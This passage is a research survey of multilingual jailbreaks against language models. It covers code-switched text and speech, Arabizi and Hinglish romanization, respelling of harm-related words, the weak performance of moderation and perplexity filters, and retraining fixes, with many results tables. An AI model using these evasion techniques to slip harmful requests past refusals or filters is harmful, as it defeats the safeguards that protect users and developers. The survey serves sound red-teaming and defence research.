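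The effect of rare languages may also have shrunk since 2024. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) tested models with MultiJail requests in English and four poorly supported languages and found low rates of harmful answers throughout. Language was related to how answers divided among harmful, harmless and off topic, but not significantly to whether they were harmful. This result covers requests translated in a single message and can't be assumed to hold for prompts that mix languages.

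### Two languages at a time

Zhou and colleagues ran a cleaner test in October 2026. They split each harmful request into an instruction and a subject, and wrote each part in English, Chinese or Spanish while keeping the rest of the sentence in English. With a harmless request, "Write a recipe for lentil soup", the two versions of interest would be:

- "Escribe una receta for lentil soup" (Spanish instruction)
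- "Write a recipe for sopa de lentejas" (Spanish subject)

The two versions of each prompt mean the same thing and mix the same two languages, but one has the instruction in the foreign language and the other has the subject in it. The table gives the difference in refusal rate between them, in percentage points, on 190 harmful requests. A positive number means that the model refused more often when the instruction was in the foreign language.

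| Model | Spanish | Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| DeepSeek | 5.3 | −0.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 13.7 | 2.6 |

The effects are small compared with those from 2024. Zhou and colleagues planned four comparisons in advance, on Gemini and DeepSeek, and none was statistically significant after correction for six tests. Mistral's 13.7-point effect remained significant after correction, but they added that model after seeing the first results, so someone should repeat the test before relying on it.

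A broader comparison of the first two models gave clearer results. Putting the subject in Chinese or Spanish instead of English, whatever the language of the instruction, lowered Gemini's refusal rate by 8.3 points for Chinese and 6.7 for Spanish. Putting it in Spanish lowered DeepSeek's by 6.3. Changing the language of the instruction had no detectable effect on either model. These results fit the idea that refusals depend heavily on recognizing harmful content in a familiar form, but the amount of foreign text could also explain them. In Chinese, the translated subjects averaged 14 characters and the instructions only 6, so prompts with a Chinese subject contained more foreign text than prompts with a Chinese instruction. Zhou and colleagues say their design can't distinguish between these explanations.

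GPT-5.4-mini refused between 97.4% and 99.5% of the requests in each of the nine language combinations, which suggests that the weakness is not inherent to mixed text. Either its safety training was broader or it generalizes better, but OpenAI has not published enough about that training to tell which.

Zhou and colleagues took several precautions that earlier studies lacked. They asked Gemini separately to pick out the instruction and the subject, and it recovered both in 70% of prompts. When they kept only the requests where it did so in both versions, the gaps were 4.6 points for Spanish and 6.0 for Chinese, close to the original 5.3. Two people labelled 185 answers without knowing which model had written them. The automatic judge agreed with the final human labels on refusal in 182 cases and on unsafe content in 178.

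The 190 prompts underrepresent some kinds of request. The set started with 300, but automatic checks for problems such as lost meaning removed every copyright request and all but 3 of the 20 on chemical and biological harm. The prompts are still artificial, because a translation system produced the foreign phrases and a program inserted them. According to Sheth and colleagues, people find only 60% to 65% of synthetic mixed-language text acceptable.

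Whether English is the host language may matter even more. Sheth and colleagues report that foreign words in an English sentence tend to make models perform worse, while English words in a sentence of another language often help. Most Hinglish is Hindi with English words mixed in, so it might be easier for a model to understand than English with Hindi phrases. But a model can understand a request without recognizing harm in it. In *Indi-RomCoM* (2026), most models scored below 50% at detecting harm in romanized Indian-language text mixed with English.

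### Mixed speech

People probably code-switch more in speech than in writing, and many assistants now accept spoken input. In *SpeechJBB*, Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani (2026) tested nine models that take audio directly. They translated 100 harmful and 100 matching harmless requests from English into French, German, Italian and Spanish, and had GPT-4o mix each pair of languages by replacing 40% to 60% of the words. When English was one of the pair, the other language was always the host. A speech synthesizer read the prompts aloud, and native speakers checked both the text and the recordings. The resulting prompts are much closer to real bilingual speech than ten-language sentences are, although the voices are synthetic, with no hesitation or background noise.

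The judge, GPT-4.1, sorted answers into refusals, harmful answers and *deflections*, which neither refuse nor address the request. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers:

| Model | One language | English with another | Two languages, neither English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.7 | 2.6 | 7.9 |
| Gemma 3n | 4.6 | 3.8 | 14.2 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 5.2 | 7.3 | 12.3 |
| GPT-4o | 6.8 | 7.8 | 16.8 |
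| Qwen2.5-Omni | 8.8 | 10.8 | 15.7 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 23.6 | 24.0 | 27.8 |
| Gemma 4 | 24.2 | 29.8 | 33.0 |
| SALMoNN | 24.8 | 19.5 | 10.7 |
| Voxtral | 46.8 | 47.8 | 49.8 |
| Average | 16.4 | 17.0 | 20.9 |

Mixing English with another language made little difference on average, and three models did slightly or clearly better on these prompts. Mixing two other languages had a larger effect. Ceccatelli and colleagues suggest that including English keeps the models' behavior more stable because English dominates their training data.

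The baseline makes this comparison a little unfair. The "one language" column averages five languages, including English, which usually had the lowest rate. Each mix should be compared with the average of its own languages. That would raise the baseline and shrink the gap for a mix of French and German, but lower the baseline and widen the gap for a mix of English and French. The true difference between the two kinds of mixing is therefore probably smaller than the table suggests.

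As in the text studies, refusals changed more than harmful answers. The average refusal rate was 11.8 percentage points lower for mixes without English than for single languages, while deflections rose by 7.3 points and harmful answers by 4.5. The judge was least reliable at separating deflections from harmful answers. It agreed with human labels on only 77% of answers to a German–Italian mix, and the two human annotators disagreed mostly about the same distinction. The rise in harmful answers is therefore less certain than the fall in refusals.

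Ceccatelli and colleagues used harmless requests to check comprehension. The models complied with 70.9% of these requests in single languages and 55.7% in mixes without English, while deflections rose from 4.6% to 16.7%. So the models understood the mixed speech less well. The number of harmful answers still went up, although worse understanding alone should have reduced it. Voxtral handled 68.5% of the harmless mixed requests properly and gave harmful answers to about half of the harmful ones.

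SALMoNN is the exception, but its falling rate isn't evidence of good safety training. The model did very badly on a test of transcribing ordinary speech, and it refused 61.8% of harmless requests even when they were in a single language.

Ceccatelli and colleagues also tried a remedy that needs no retraining. They added instructions telling the model to restate an unclear request in English and confirm what the user wanted before answering. Seven of the nine models then refused more of the harmful requests, but all nine refused more of the harmless ones. Voxtral's harmful answers fell from 48% to 22%, while its refusals of harmless requests rose from 7% to 69%. GPT-4o's refusals of harmful requests rose by less than two percentage points, while its refusals of harmless ones rose from 11% to 89%.

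## Romanized requests and phonetic spelling

People who write Arabic or Hindi in Latin letters seldom follow a formal scheme. Scholarly schemes give each letter of the original script its own Latin symbol, often with an added dot or line, so anyone who knows the scheme can restore the original. Linguists and language learners use these schemes, but hardly anyone texts in them. In messages people spell by ear, as in Hinglish, Roman Urdu (Urdu in Latin letters) and *Arabizi*, which uses digits for Arabic sounds that have no Latin letter.

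| Word | Usual script | Scholarly spelling | Some chat spellings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "morning" in Arabic | صباح | ṣabāḥ | sabah, saba7, 9aba7 |
| "should" in Hindi | चाहिए | cāhie | chahiye, chahie, chaiye |
| "food" in Hindi | खाना | khānā | khana, khaana |
| "food" in Urdu | کھانا | khānā | khana, khaana |

Some digits resemble the letters they replace, such as 7 for ح and 3, which looks like a reversed ع. Other spellings vary between writers. For example, ق may appear as q, g, 2, 8 or 9, partly because its pronunciation differs between dialects.

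Chat spelling also loses information. Hindi distinguishes काम ("work") from कम ("less") by vowel length. A careful writer might type *kaam* and *kam*, but many people type *kam* for both. Writers also drop vowels, as in Khullar and colleagues' example "Khane me kya kya le skte hai", a question about what one can eat in which *sakte* ("can") is shortened to *skte*. A model has to recover such words from the context.

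Romanization can also make related languages look more alike. Hindi and Urdu share much of their everyday vocabulary. The words खाना and کھانا have no characters in common, but they are often spelled the same in Latin letters. Safety training on romanized Hindi might therefore also help Urdu speakers, though none of the studies below tested this.

### Arabic in Latin letters

Al Ghanim, Almohaimeed and colleagues (*Jailbreaking LLMs with Arabic Transliteration and Arabizi*, 2024) used GPT-3.5 to translate 520 harmful English requests into formal Arabic and corrected the translations. They then converted each one, letter by letter, into a scholarly romanization and two versions of chat spelling, one with digits and one without. They sent all of these to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet and read the answers themselves, because automatic checks could not handle odd replies, such as when a model mistook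 a request about a bomb for a question about a desert in Egypt.

They sorted the answers into refusals (including advice against the request), bare translations or conversions of the request, misunderstandings, and unsafe answers. All figures are percentages of the 520 requests:

| Model and written form | Refused | Only translated | Misunderstood | Unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4, Arabic script | 95.2 | 0 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
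| GPT-4, scholarly | 35.8 | 23.5 | 28.7 | 12.1 |
| GPT-4, chat without digits | 32.3 | 11.2 | 46.4 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4, chat with digits | 17.1 | 18.5 | 61.0 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, Arabic script | 99.2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, scholarly | 90.2 | 0 | 7.1 | 2.9 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, chat without digits | 60.8 | 1.7 | 32.9 | 4.6 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, chat with digits | 44.8 | 1.4 | 52.1 | 1.9 |

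GPT-4's refusal rate fell by 78 percentage points when requests were written in chat spelling with digits, but its rate of unsafe answers rose by only one point. In nearly all the cases where it no longer refused, it misread the request or only translated it. Counting every non-refusal as a successful attack would give a success rate of 83% for this form, but only 3.5% of the answers could have helped anyone do harm.

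The safety training still worked less well in Latin letters. Among GPT-4's answers that were either refusals or unsafe, the unsafe share was about 3% in Arabic script, 17% in chat spelling with digits, 24% in chat spelling without digits and 25% in the scholarly form. GPT-4 gave the most unsafe answers in the form it misread least, so its misreading was hiding some of the gap.

A refusal doesn't always show that the model understood the request, either. At least 14% of Claude's refusals of requests in scholarly romanization cited copyright, which was irrelevant. When Al Ghanim and colleagues asked for a blog post encouraging friendship and love, Claude wrote it if they asked in English or Arabic script, but declined on copyright grounds if they asked in scholarly romanization. Ordinary users making the same request that way would have been refused too.

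The test text differs from what people type. Letter-by-letter conversion turns the Arabic word for "long" into *6wyl*, but many people would write out the vowels, as in *taweel*. The source was also formal Arabic, whereas people mostly chat in their own dialect. GPT-4 might have misunderstood real Arabizi less often than the 61% measured in the test, and given more unsafe answers as a result. Native speakers are least likely to use the scholarly form, which produced GPT-4's highest unsafe rate.

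Al Ghanim and colleagues also tested a fix. They gave GPT-4 a standing instruction to convert unusual written forms to the original form, then translate the request into English with attention to how words sound and which words go together, before answering. On the scholarly form, unsafe answers fell from 12.1% to 0.8% and misunderstandings from 28.7% to 15.6%, while refusals rose from 35.8% to 83.3%. They did not report the effect on harmless requests, which matters because similar instructions to restate mixed speech in English made GPT-4o refuse most of the harmless requests that Ceccatelli and colleagues gave it.

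Both models are long out of date, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

### Hinglish spelled by ear

Aswal and Jaiswal (2025), in *Phonetic Perturbations Reveal Tokenizer-Rooted Safety Gaps in LLMs*, studied phonetically spelled Hinglish, which models read much better. People who write Hinglish often spell the English words by ear too, so "design" becomes *dezain*. Aswal and Jaiswal call these spellings phonetic perturbations and argue that pretraining text is full of them while safety training uses standard spelling.

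The study reworded 460 harmful requests, 20 from each of 23 categories, and prepared three versions of each by hand or with some automatic help: English, Hinglish in ordinary spelling, and Hinglish with some words respelled by ear. The respelling affected about 11% of each prompt on average. Each version was sent six times, at different randomness settings, to GPT-4o mini and three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

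GPT-4o mini judged whether each answer was harmful and whether it was relevant to the request. *Relevance* here is the share of answers on topic after leaving out refusals:

relevance = relevant answers ÷ (relevant answers + irrelevant answers)

The table gives both measures in percent:

| Model | Attack success, English | Attack success, Hinglish | Attack success, respelled | Relevance, English | Relevance, Hinglish | Relevance, respelled |
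| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.4 | 24.8 | 49.7 | 100.0 | 99.4 | 98.8 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 5.9 | 34.3 | 62.8 | 98.8 | 98.5 | 94.6 |
| Gemma 1.1 (7B) | 24.5 | 65.0 | 54.7 | 98.4 | 89.4 | 65.0 |
| Mistral (7B) | 67.6 | 74.1 | 68.0 | 98.8 | 94.0 | 74.5 |

With 460 prompts, the 95% confidence intervals on attack success are about ±2–4 points, so the increases for GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 are far too large to be chance. Those two models also stayed on topic, so unlike in the Arabizi study, poor comprehension can't explain much of the change.

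Mistral already answered two thirds of the harmful requests when they were written in plain English, so it had little safe behaviour to lose. Aswal and Jaiswal say that attack success rose from English to respelled text in all four models, but Mistral's rose by only 0.4 points.

The effect of spelling was also narrower than the paper's title implies. Aswal and Jaiswal repeated the test with four jailbreak templates added to the prompts, three existing and one their own. In 20 comparisons across the four models and five conditions, respelling raised attack success significantly over ordinary Hinglish only for GPT-4o mini and Llama 3, both without a template.

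The judge was one of the models under test. Human annotators checked a sample of its scores on English answers from GPT-4o mini and on respelled Hinglish answers from Gemma, and agreed with it well (intraclass correlations of 0.86 and 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement). They did not check its scores on GPT-4o mini's answers to Hinglish prompts, which produced one of the two most important results.

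### What the filters caught

Aswal and Jaiswal then ran the prompts through OpenAI's moderation service, which developers can use as a guard model. It flagged about 61% of the harmful English prompts and about 7% of the respelled Hinglish ones. They give no figure for Hinglish in ordinary spelling, so the drop could come from the Hindi, the respelling or both.

They also tested a filter based on *perplexity*, which measures how improbable a text is to a language model:

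perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(tokenᵢ | the tokens before it))

Some developers block prompts with very high perplexity, meaning text that a language model predicts poorly, because certain automated attacks produce gibberish. Measured with the old model GPT-2, the average perplexity of harmful prompts was 23 in English and 420 in respelled Hinglish. But harmless prompts in respelled Hinglish averaged 440, so a filter that blocked the harmful ones would also block ordinary people who write this way.

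In a separate test of image generators, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image refused 34 of roughly 100 harmful requests in English and 27 in Hinglish, but the content filter around it blocked 39 in English and 58 in Hinglish. Together, the model and the filter stopped more Hinglish requests than English ones, so the moderation result can't be assumed to hold for all filters.

### Is the tokenizer to blame?

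Aswal and Jaiswal conclude that the problem originates in the tokenizer. They argue that respelling splits the words that would normally trigger a refusal into harmless-looking pieces, so the model still works out the meaning but its refusal training doesn't take effect.

Aswal and Jaiswal's direct evidence comes from *attribution*, which estimates how much each input token contributes to a particular output, in this case the opening of a refusal by Llama 3. In English and ordinary Hinglish, the key words contributed a lot through the model's early layers, while the fragments of respelled words contributed little. This fits the explanation that respelling works by fragmenting key words, but Aswal and Jaiswal chose the prompts for this analysis because respelling had worked on them and ordinary Hinglish mostly had not. The analysis therefore illustrates how respelling may work when it succeeds,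 but can't show how often fragmentation is responsible.

Several of their other results are harder to square with the tokenizer as the root cause.

Ordinary Hinglish raised attack success even without respelling. For Llama 3, attack success rose 28.5 points from English to ordinary Hinglish, and another 28.4 points when words were respelled. In the attribution example for ordinary Hinglish, the key English words keep their standard spelling and still count towards a refusal, so something other than the splitting of those words must have weakened refusals. It could be the romanized Hindi around them, which the safety data presumably contained little of.

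Respelling the Hinglish also sometimes changed more than spelling. In Aswal and Jaiswal's example for the attribution analysis, the respelled version translates some English words into Hindi, changing "specific" to *vishisht* and "purpose" to *uddeshy*. One of the key words whose influence fell was also translated rather than respelled. Another of their examples changes only the spelling, and it is unclear how common the translations are. Where they occur, the comparison mixes the effect of spelling with that of adding more Hindi.

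Respelling lowered attack success by 10 points for Gemma and 6 for Mistral. If broken-up words were enough to defeat safety training, attack success should have risen or stayed the same. But both models' comprehension was also much worse on the respelled text, with relevance falling by 24 and 20 points. Fragmentation may well have weakened their refusals while also impairing comprehension too much for them to give harmful answers.

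Activations inside Llama 3 also suggest that the tokenizer doesn't fully explain the failures. Aswal and Jaiswal trained linear probes (simple classifiers) to separate harmful from harmless English prompts using the activations at each of the model's 32 layers, then applied them to respelled Hinglish. Accuracy began at chance (50%), rose to about 99% in layers 7 to 17, and fell back to about 50% from layer 24 onwards. So by the middle layers, the model had combined the word fragments into a representation that the English-trained probes could classify. The failure to refuse seems to arise later.

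This evidence is limited because the harmless prompts came from a general collection of instructions, so the probes may have learned to detect subject matter or phrasing instead of harm. A probe trained on English can also fail in late layers simply because the model encodes the same information differently there.

### Copying the English answer

Aswal and Jaiswal's repair is a better test of the cause. They kept the tokenizer and the first layers of Llama 3 fixed, up to layer 17, and retrained the rest. For each pair of prompts, the original model produces a probability for every possible next token given the English version. Training then adjusts the later layers until the respelled version gives nearly the same probabilities. The quantity to minimize is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

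loss = Σ p_English(x) log [p_English(x) ÷ p_respelled(x)],

summed over the possible next tokens x. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal. (In practice they smooth both sets first.) The method needs no new examples of refusals. If the model would begin its answer to the English request with "I cannot", training makes it more likely to begin the same way for the respelled one.

They compared this with a second method, which pushes the model's internal activations for the two versions closer together. The test used 521 other harmful requests, which a chain of fine-tuned models had turned into respelled Hinglish:

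| Training | Attack success | Relevance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 46% | 94% |
| Match the activations only | 40% | 42% |
| Match the outputs only | 19% | 86% |
| Match both | 22% | 91% |

Matching the outputs cut attack success by more than half. Matching only the activations restored the probes' accuracy but did little for safety, so accurate probes didn't mean that refusals worked. This method also ruined the model's understanding of the requests.

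The respelled words still split into the same fragments after the repair, yet the model refused far more often. Fragmentation probably makes GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 less likely to refuse, but it does so because training never taught the later layers to treat the fragments like the whole words. That is close to the mismatch hypothesis of Wei and colleagues, and Aswal and Jaiswal also describe the problem as a gap between pretraining and safety training. Their repair shows that more varied training can fix much of the problem, whereas calling the tokenizer the root cause would suggest that developers need a new one.

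The repaired model still answered about one in five requests harmfully, compared with 6% for English in the main test, which used different prompts. Aswal and Jaiswal don't report whether it began to refuse harmless Hinglish questions.

### An opposite result

*IndicJR* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested 12 models in 12 South Asian languages and found that romanization made jailbreaks less successful. Averaged over models and languages, the success rate was 75.5% in native script, 41.6% in Latin letters and 48.8% when lines in the two scripts alternated. Romanization lowered the rate in all 12 languages, most in Urdu (from 80.0% to 36.9%) and least in Tamil (from 67.9% to 44.8%).

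This only appears to contradict the Hinglish results, because "success" means something different here. The requests in this comparison were harmless. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri made simple tasks from Wikipedia passages and wrapped the tasks in the kind of manipulative instructions used in jailbreaks. Each model had to reply in a fixed format, stating whether it would refuse, comply or abstain, and a reply of "comply" counted as a successful jailbreak.

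One of Pattnayak and Chowdhuri's worked examples is a short Odia text about what doors are for, with an instruction to answer in a different format. The model agreed to do the task, and they scored this as a success for the attacker. The example tests whether a model goes along with a suspicious-looking instruction, but it involves no harmful content, and many users would want the model to comply.

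The fixed format itself caused many refusals. GPT-4o refused 65% of the harmless tasks even without a manipulative wrapper, and Llama 3.3 refused 92%. When Pattnayak and Chowdhuri let models answer freely instead, refusals of harmless tasks almost disappeared, and the "jailbreak success" of the wrapped tasks rose to between 93% and 100%. They report the comparison between scripts only for the fixed format.

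It's also unclear what the models did when they didn't comply with romanized requests. The scoring rules treated any answer that broke the format as an abstention, so a model that handled Latin letters poorly and produced malformed output could look safer. The published rates make this hard to check. Sarvam 1, a model built for Indian languages, has a jailbreak success rate of 96% and an abstention rate of 85%. These can't both be right if an abstention counts as a failed jailbreak, so the two rates presumably use different denominators.

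The drop was 64 points for Gemma 2 (9B), 53 for Llama 3.1 (405B), 9 for GPT-4o, and almost nothing for Qwen 1.5 (7B) and Sarvam 1. Aswal and Jaiswal use tokenization to explain the opposite effect, but Pattnayak and Chowdhuri attribute the drop to it. They found that the change in success had a correlation of about 0.3 with the share of Latin letters in the prompt and about −0.3 with the number of bytes per character. Each measure accounts for only about a tenth of the variation. Latin letters also take fewer bytes than the letters of these scripts, so both measures mostly reflect which script the prompt was in and can't separate the effect of tokenization from that of script.

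A transliteration program produced the study's romanized text, which is therefore more regular than chat spelling. The study is weak evidence about romanized requests for harmful help. It is better evidence that romanization makes models more likely to refuse requests or less able to carry them out, which also affects users with harmless requests.

### Understood, but sorted wrongly

Khullar and colleagues measured this effect on users in real messages to a maternal-health service. In their sample, 56% of messages were in Latin letters, and the models did about 8.6% worse on them on average. They reached their estimate of nearly 2 million extra errors by applying these two figures to the 41 million people the organization has served. The estimate is best read as a rough order of magnitude. The sample was stratified to cover six languages besides English, so 56% may not be the share among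 all messages, and a drop in an accuracy score doesn't translate directly into a number of mistakes.

The paper's most interesting claim is that models often understand a romanized message and still fail to act on it. To test this, the researchers had GPT-5.1 judge whether the written reasoning of Qwen3-32B, an open model, showed that it had understood the message. In one example where it misunderstood, a woman who is seven months pregnant writes in romanized Punjabi that she can't feel the baby move, and the reasoning describes a seven-month-old baby who isn't moving.

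The table shows how often the model had understood the romanized messages it sorted wrongly. The last column is based on the health prompts that GPT-4o had put into both scripts, limited to the easier ones that the model understood in both. It gives the remaining difference between the scripts in weighted F1, a combined accuracy score.

| Language | Errors despite understanding, real messages | Errors despite understanding, translated prompts | Romanized minus native script, where both were understood |
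| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hindi | 72.6% | 91.8% | −2.0 points |
| Punjabi | 46.6% | 82.0% | +0.8 |
| Marathi | 38.7% | 66.5% | −8.9 |
| Nepali | 34.4% | 61.5% | −4.7 |
| Telugu | 26.1% | 30.9% | −1.0 |
| Kannada | 19.4% | 30.5% | −11.2 |

So the claim holds for most errors in Hindi, while in Telugu and Kannada the model usually hadn't understood the message at all. But the first two columns don't show that romanization caused the errors, because a model can understand a message and still misclassify it in any script. The last column suggests that this explains most of the Hindi errors, since it shows almost no gap between scripts for Hindi. The evidence for a penalty from script alone is strongest in Kannada and Marathi, but even there it comes from only 145 and 263 pairs of prompts, one model, and a judge that accepted minor distortions as adequate understanding.

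On prompts the model had understood in both scripts, it averaged 74.8 in native script and 70.9 in Latin letters across all six Indian languages, compared with 74.7 in English. The gap between English and native script had disappeared, but the model still scored about four points lower on romanized prompts.

Converting the messages back to native script recovered most of the loss. When GPT-4o rewrote the romanized messages before sorting them, its score rose from 75.9 to 80.1, and the open model Qwen3-80B's score rose from 70.5 to 78.0. Translating the messages into English helped slightly less.

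Conversion can also make results worse. When Khullar and colleagues told GPT-4o to convert every message itself and reason step by step before choosing a label, it recognized only 51.7% of romanized emergencies, down from 64.3%. The reasoning step may also have contributed to the drop. They got the best results by having the model label each message as written and converting only those it labelled as having insufficient information. GPT-4o then recognized 69.3% of romanized emergencies, and only about a quarter of messages needed conversion.

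### When romanization weakens safe behaviour

Romanization weakens refusals most when a model reads the text well and would have refused the same request in English. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 met both conditions on Hinglish. Compared with English, respelled Hinglish raised attack success almost fivefold for GPT-4o mini and more than tenfold for Llama 3. If a model reads the text badly, as GPT-4 did with Arabizi, it mostly gives useless answers, and the weakness may appear only in a later model that reads the text better. If a model rarely refuses such requests in English, romanization can't lower its refusal rate much.

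For people with ordinary questions, the order is nearly reversed. They lose most in the languages that models read worst in Latin letters, such as Kannada, so better comprehension would help them. For harmful requests, it could make matters worse unless safety training is also broadened.

The largest gap in this evidence is the age of the models tested. Aswal and Jaiswal tested harmful text requests on models released in 2024 or earlier, and the Arabizi study used even older ones. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini refused mixed-language prompts almost perfectly, which suggests that newer models may do much better, but those prompts kept English as the main language and used standard spelling. A convincing test on current models would use requests that Hindi, Urdu and Arabic speakers typed in their own way, and include harmless questions in the same spelling.

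## How tokenization breaks up rare scripts and altered spellings

Aswal and Jaiswal found that models stopped refusing respelled Hinglish prompts and attributed this to the tokenizer. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri gave the same explanation for their finding that romanized prompts made jailbreaks less successful. The explanation needs closer testing because it has been used to account for opposite results.

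Token fragmentation can happen in three ways. These examples use the small tokenizer from the first section, which learned its merges from "cook", "book" and "moon":

| Cause | Text | Tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (standard spelling) | cook | cook |
| Script that was rare in the tokenizer's training text | क्या | 12 single bytes |
| Changed spelling | cooook | c, oo, ook |
| Different split of unchanged text | cook | c, ook |

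However much the tokenizer breaks up a rare script or altered spelling, the result is still the *canonical tokenization*, the one sequence the tokenizer always produces for that text. A *non-canonical* split gives the model the same text as a sequence the tokenizer would never produce. Users cannot cause this by typing, because typed text always passes through the tokenizer.

### Bytes, characters and words

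Hindi and Urdu speakers would ask the dinner question in the same words, so it can be written in three scripts without translation:

| Script | The question | Characters | Bytes | Bytes per character |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Latin | aaj raat ke khane mein kya banaun? | 34 | 34 | 1.0 |
| Arabic (Urdu) | آج رات کے کھانے میں کیا بناؤں؟ | 30 | 54 | 1.8 |
| Devanagari (Hindi) | आज रात के खाने में क्या बनाऊँ? | 30 | 76 | 2.5 |

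The counts treat each code point, including spaces, as a character. A tokenizer that starts from bytes can't split text any further, so the byte count is the most tokens a text can take. If none of the tokenizer's merges applied, the question would take 34 tokens in Latin letters and 76 in Devanagari, or about 5 and 11 per word. If the tokenizer had a token for every word, the question would take 8 tokens in any script, one for each of its seven words and one for the question mark.

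Where a real tokenizer falls between these limits depends on how much text in that language it was trained on. A script with more bytes per character therefore does not always give the model more tokens per word to process. A Devanagari word that was common in the training text may be one token, while a Latin-script word from a language that was rare in it may be five.

Some tokenizers start from whole characters instead of bytes and need a rule for characters missing from their vocabulary. The usual rule, *byte fallback*, replaces the missing character with its bytes. In hexadecimal notation, the Hindi consonant क becomes E0 A4 95 and ख becomes E0 A4 96. The first two bytes are the same for every basic Hindi consonant, so only the third identifies the consonant. A model can learn to read such sequences, but only if its training included enough of them.

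### Altered spellings and the first word of the reply

Li and colleagues give the most detailed account of how changed spelling might weaken refusals. They tested five open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters by measuring the gap described in the first section, which is positive when a reply is heading towards a refusal.

For each model they took the requests with a positive gap out of 50 harmful ones in English. They then altered the spelling so that words split into more tokens while a person could still read them, and measured the gap again. In four of the models, an automatic judge also rated answers to the requests whose gap had turned negative:

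| Model | Positive gap before | Negative gap after | Fully harmful answers | Partly harmful | Not harmful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 (4B) | 49 | 42 (86%) | 3 | 9 | 29 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 49 | 41 (84%) | not judged | not judged | not judged |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 41 | 41 (100%) | 5 | 11 | 25 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 49 | 39 (80%) | 10 | 12 | 17 |
| Mistral (7B) | 50 | 46 (92%) | 12 | 18 | 16 |

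The models lost the refusal signal at the first word on 80% to 100% of these requests, but only 48% of the judged answers were even partly harmful, and 18% were fully harmful. Other things must therefore also stop harmful answers.

The 80% to 100% range is weak evidence about ordinary typing, because the researchers searched for the alterations that would lower the gap most. When they placed the same kind of changes at random in requests to Qwen 3, the gap turned negative for 29% of requests, even with 20 tries for each, compared with 86% when they searched.

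The 48% is also uncertain. The judge received only the first 300 characters of each answer, so it would have missed harm that came later. Some of the harmful answers also probably had nothing to do with the spelling. Mistral had a positive gap on all 50 original requests, but it refused only 52 of 100 unaltered requests in a test. Llama 3.1 refused 88 of the 100, so its results are easier to interpret. Of its 39 judged answers, 22 were at least partly harmful.

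#### Split words or missed meaning?

Li and colleagues argue that the damage comes from splitting the words that signal harm. In one experiment, they tested about 520,000 single-letter changes to harmful requests across four models. Every change altered the token sequence, but only 13% to 25% moved the gap by more than one point, and those were mostly in words related to the harm. Changing the tokens is therefore not enough by itself to weaken a refusal.

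They also compared altering one harm-related word with altering one neutral word. Altering the harm-related word got past refusals more often in all six models, by 16 to 28 percentage points when they allowed many attempts. When a judge rated the content of the answers instead of looking for refusal phrases, the difference remained in only four of the six.

These results fit their explanation, but they would also be expected if the models had failed to read the important word. In another test, Li and colleagues asked each model what 20 altered safety-related words referred to, and the models got between 30% and 60% right. They call this substantial comprehension, but the models still missed at least 40% of the words, though a whole sentence would give them more context. A model that doesn't know what a request is about has no reason to refuse it, and it may also give a useless answer, which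 would help explain why half of the judged answers were not harmful.

Some models resisted altered spelling better when they could work out the meaning before answering. When Qwen 3 wrote out its reasoning first, its attack success rate on 200 altered requests fell from 5.5% to 1.5%. Nearly all its refusals came after reasoning in which it restored the garbled words. Instructing Mistral, which doesn't reason by default, to analyse the request first raised its refusal rate from 36% to 62%. The same instruction did not help Llama 3.1, whose refusal rate went from 70% to 64%. Most leading models now reason before they answer, so altered spelling may be less effective against them than against these small models.

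Their case that the cause lies in safety training rests on two findings from the first section. Their scan of public safety data found no deliberately altered spellings, and *base models*, which have had only pretraining, had hardly any refusal signal to disrupt. Qwen 2.5's base model had an average gap of +1.6 when it received plain text and −0.3 when the request was in chat format. The small gap in base models therefore depends partly on the prompt format, but both figures are far below the chat version's +13.6. Adding the missing training data would test more directly whether its absence is the cause.

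### Training on altered spellings

Li and colleagues trained 55 versions of the five models, some with refusal fine-tuning and others with *direct preference optimization* (DPO), a kind of preference training that needs no second model. In many versions, half of the harmful training requests had the same kinds of altered spellings as the later test.

The training did not change the models' original weights. It used LoRA, a cheap method that leaves each large matrix of weights W as it is and learns a small correction:

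new weights = W + BA,

up to a scaling factor, where B and A are narrow matrices. Here their rank was 16, which limits how much the training can change the model.

The test had 200 harmful requests that were not part of the training, with up to 200 altered versions of each, and counted partly harmful answers as successes. To measure over-refusal, the researchers used 250 harmless questions from XSTest, a test set whose questions sound dangerous but aren't, such as how to kill a process on a computer. The table gives percentages for models trained on a mixture that included altered spellings:

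| Model | Attack success, untrained | After DPO | After refusal fine-tuning | Over-refusal, untrained | After DPO | After refusal fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 | 37.0 | 35.5 | 6.0 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 66.8 |
| Mistral | 35.0 | 28.0 | 30.5 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 30.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 8.0 | 11.0 | 8.5 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 32.4 |
| Qwen 3 | 8.5 | 11.0 | 7.5 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 13.6 |
| Gemma 3 | 14.0 | 18.0 | 1.5 | 6.0 | 5.6 | 66.8 |

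DPO did not affect over-refusal, but it did not reliably reduce harmful answers. Its one apparent success, on Mistral, was unstable. Four training runs that differed only in random seed produced attack success rates of 20%, 22%, 25% and 37%, compared with 35% before training.

Refusal fine-tuning made Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 much safer, but they then refused two thirds of the harmless questions.

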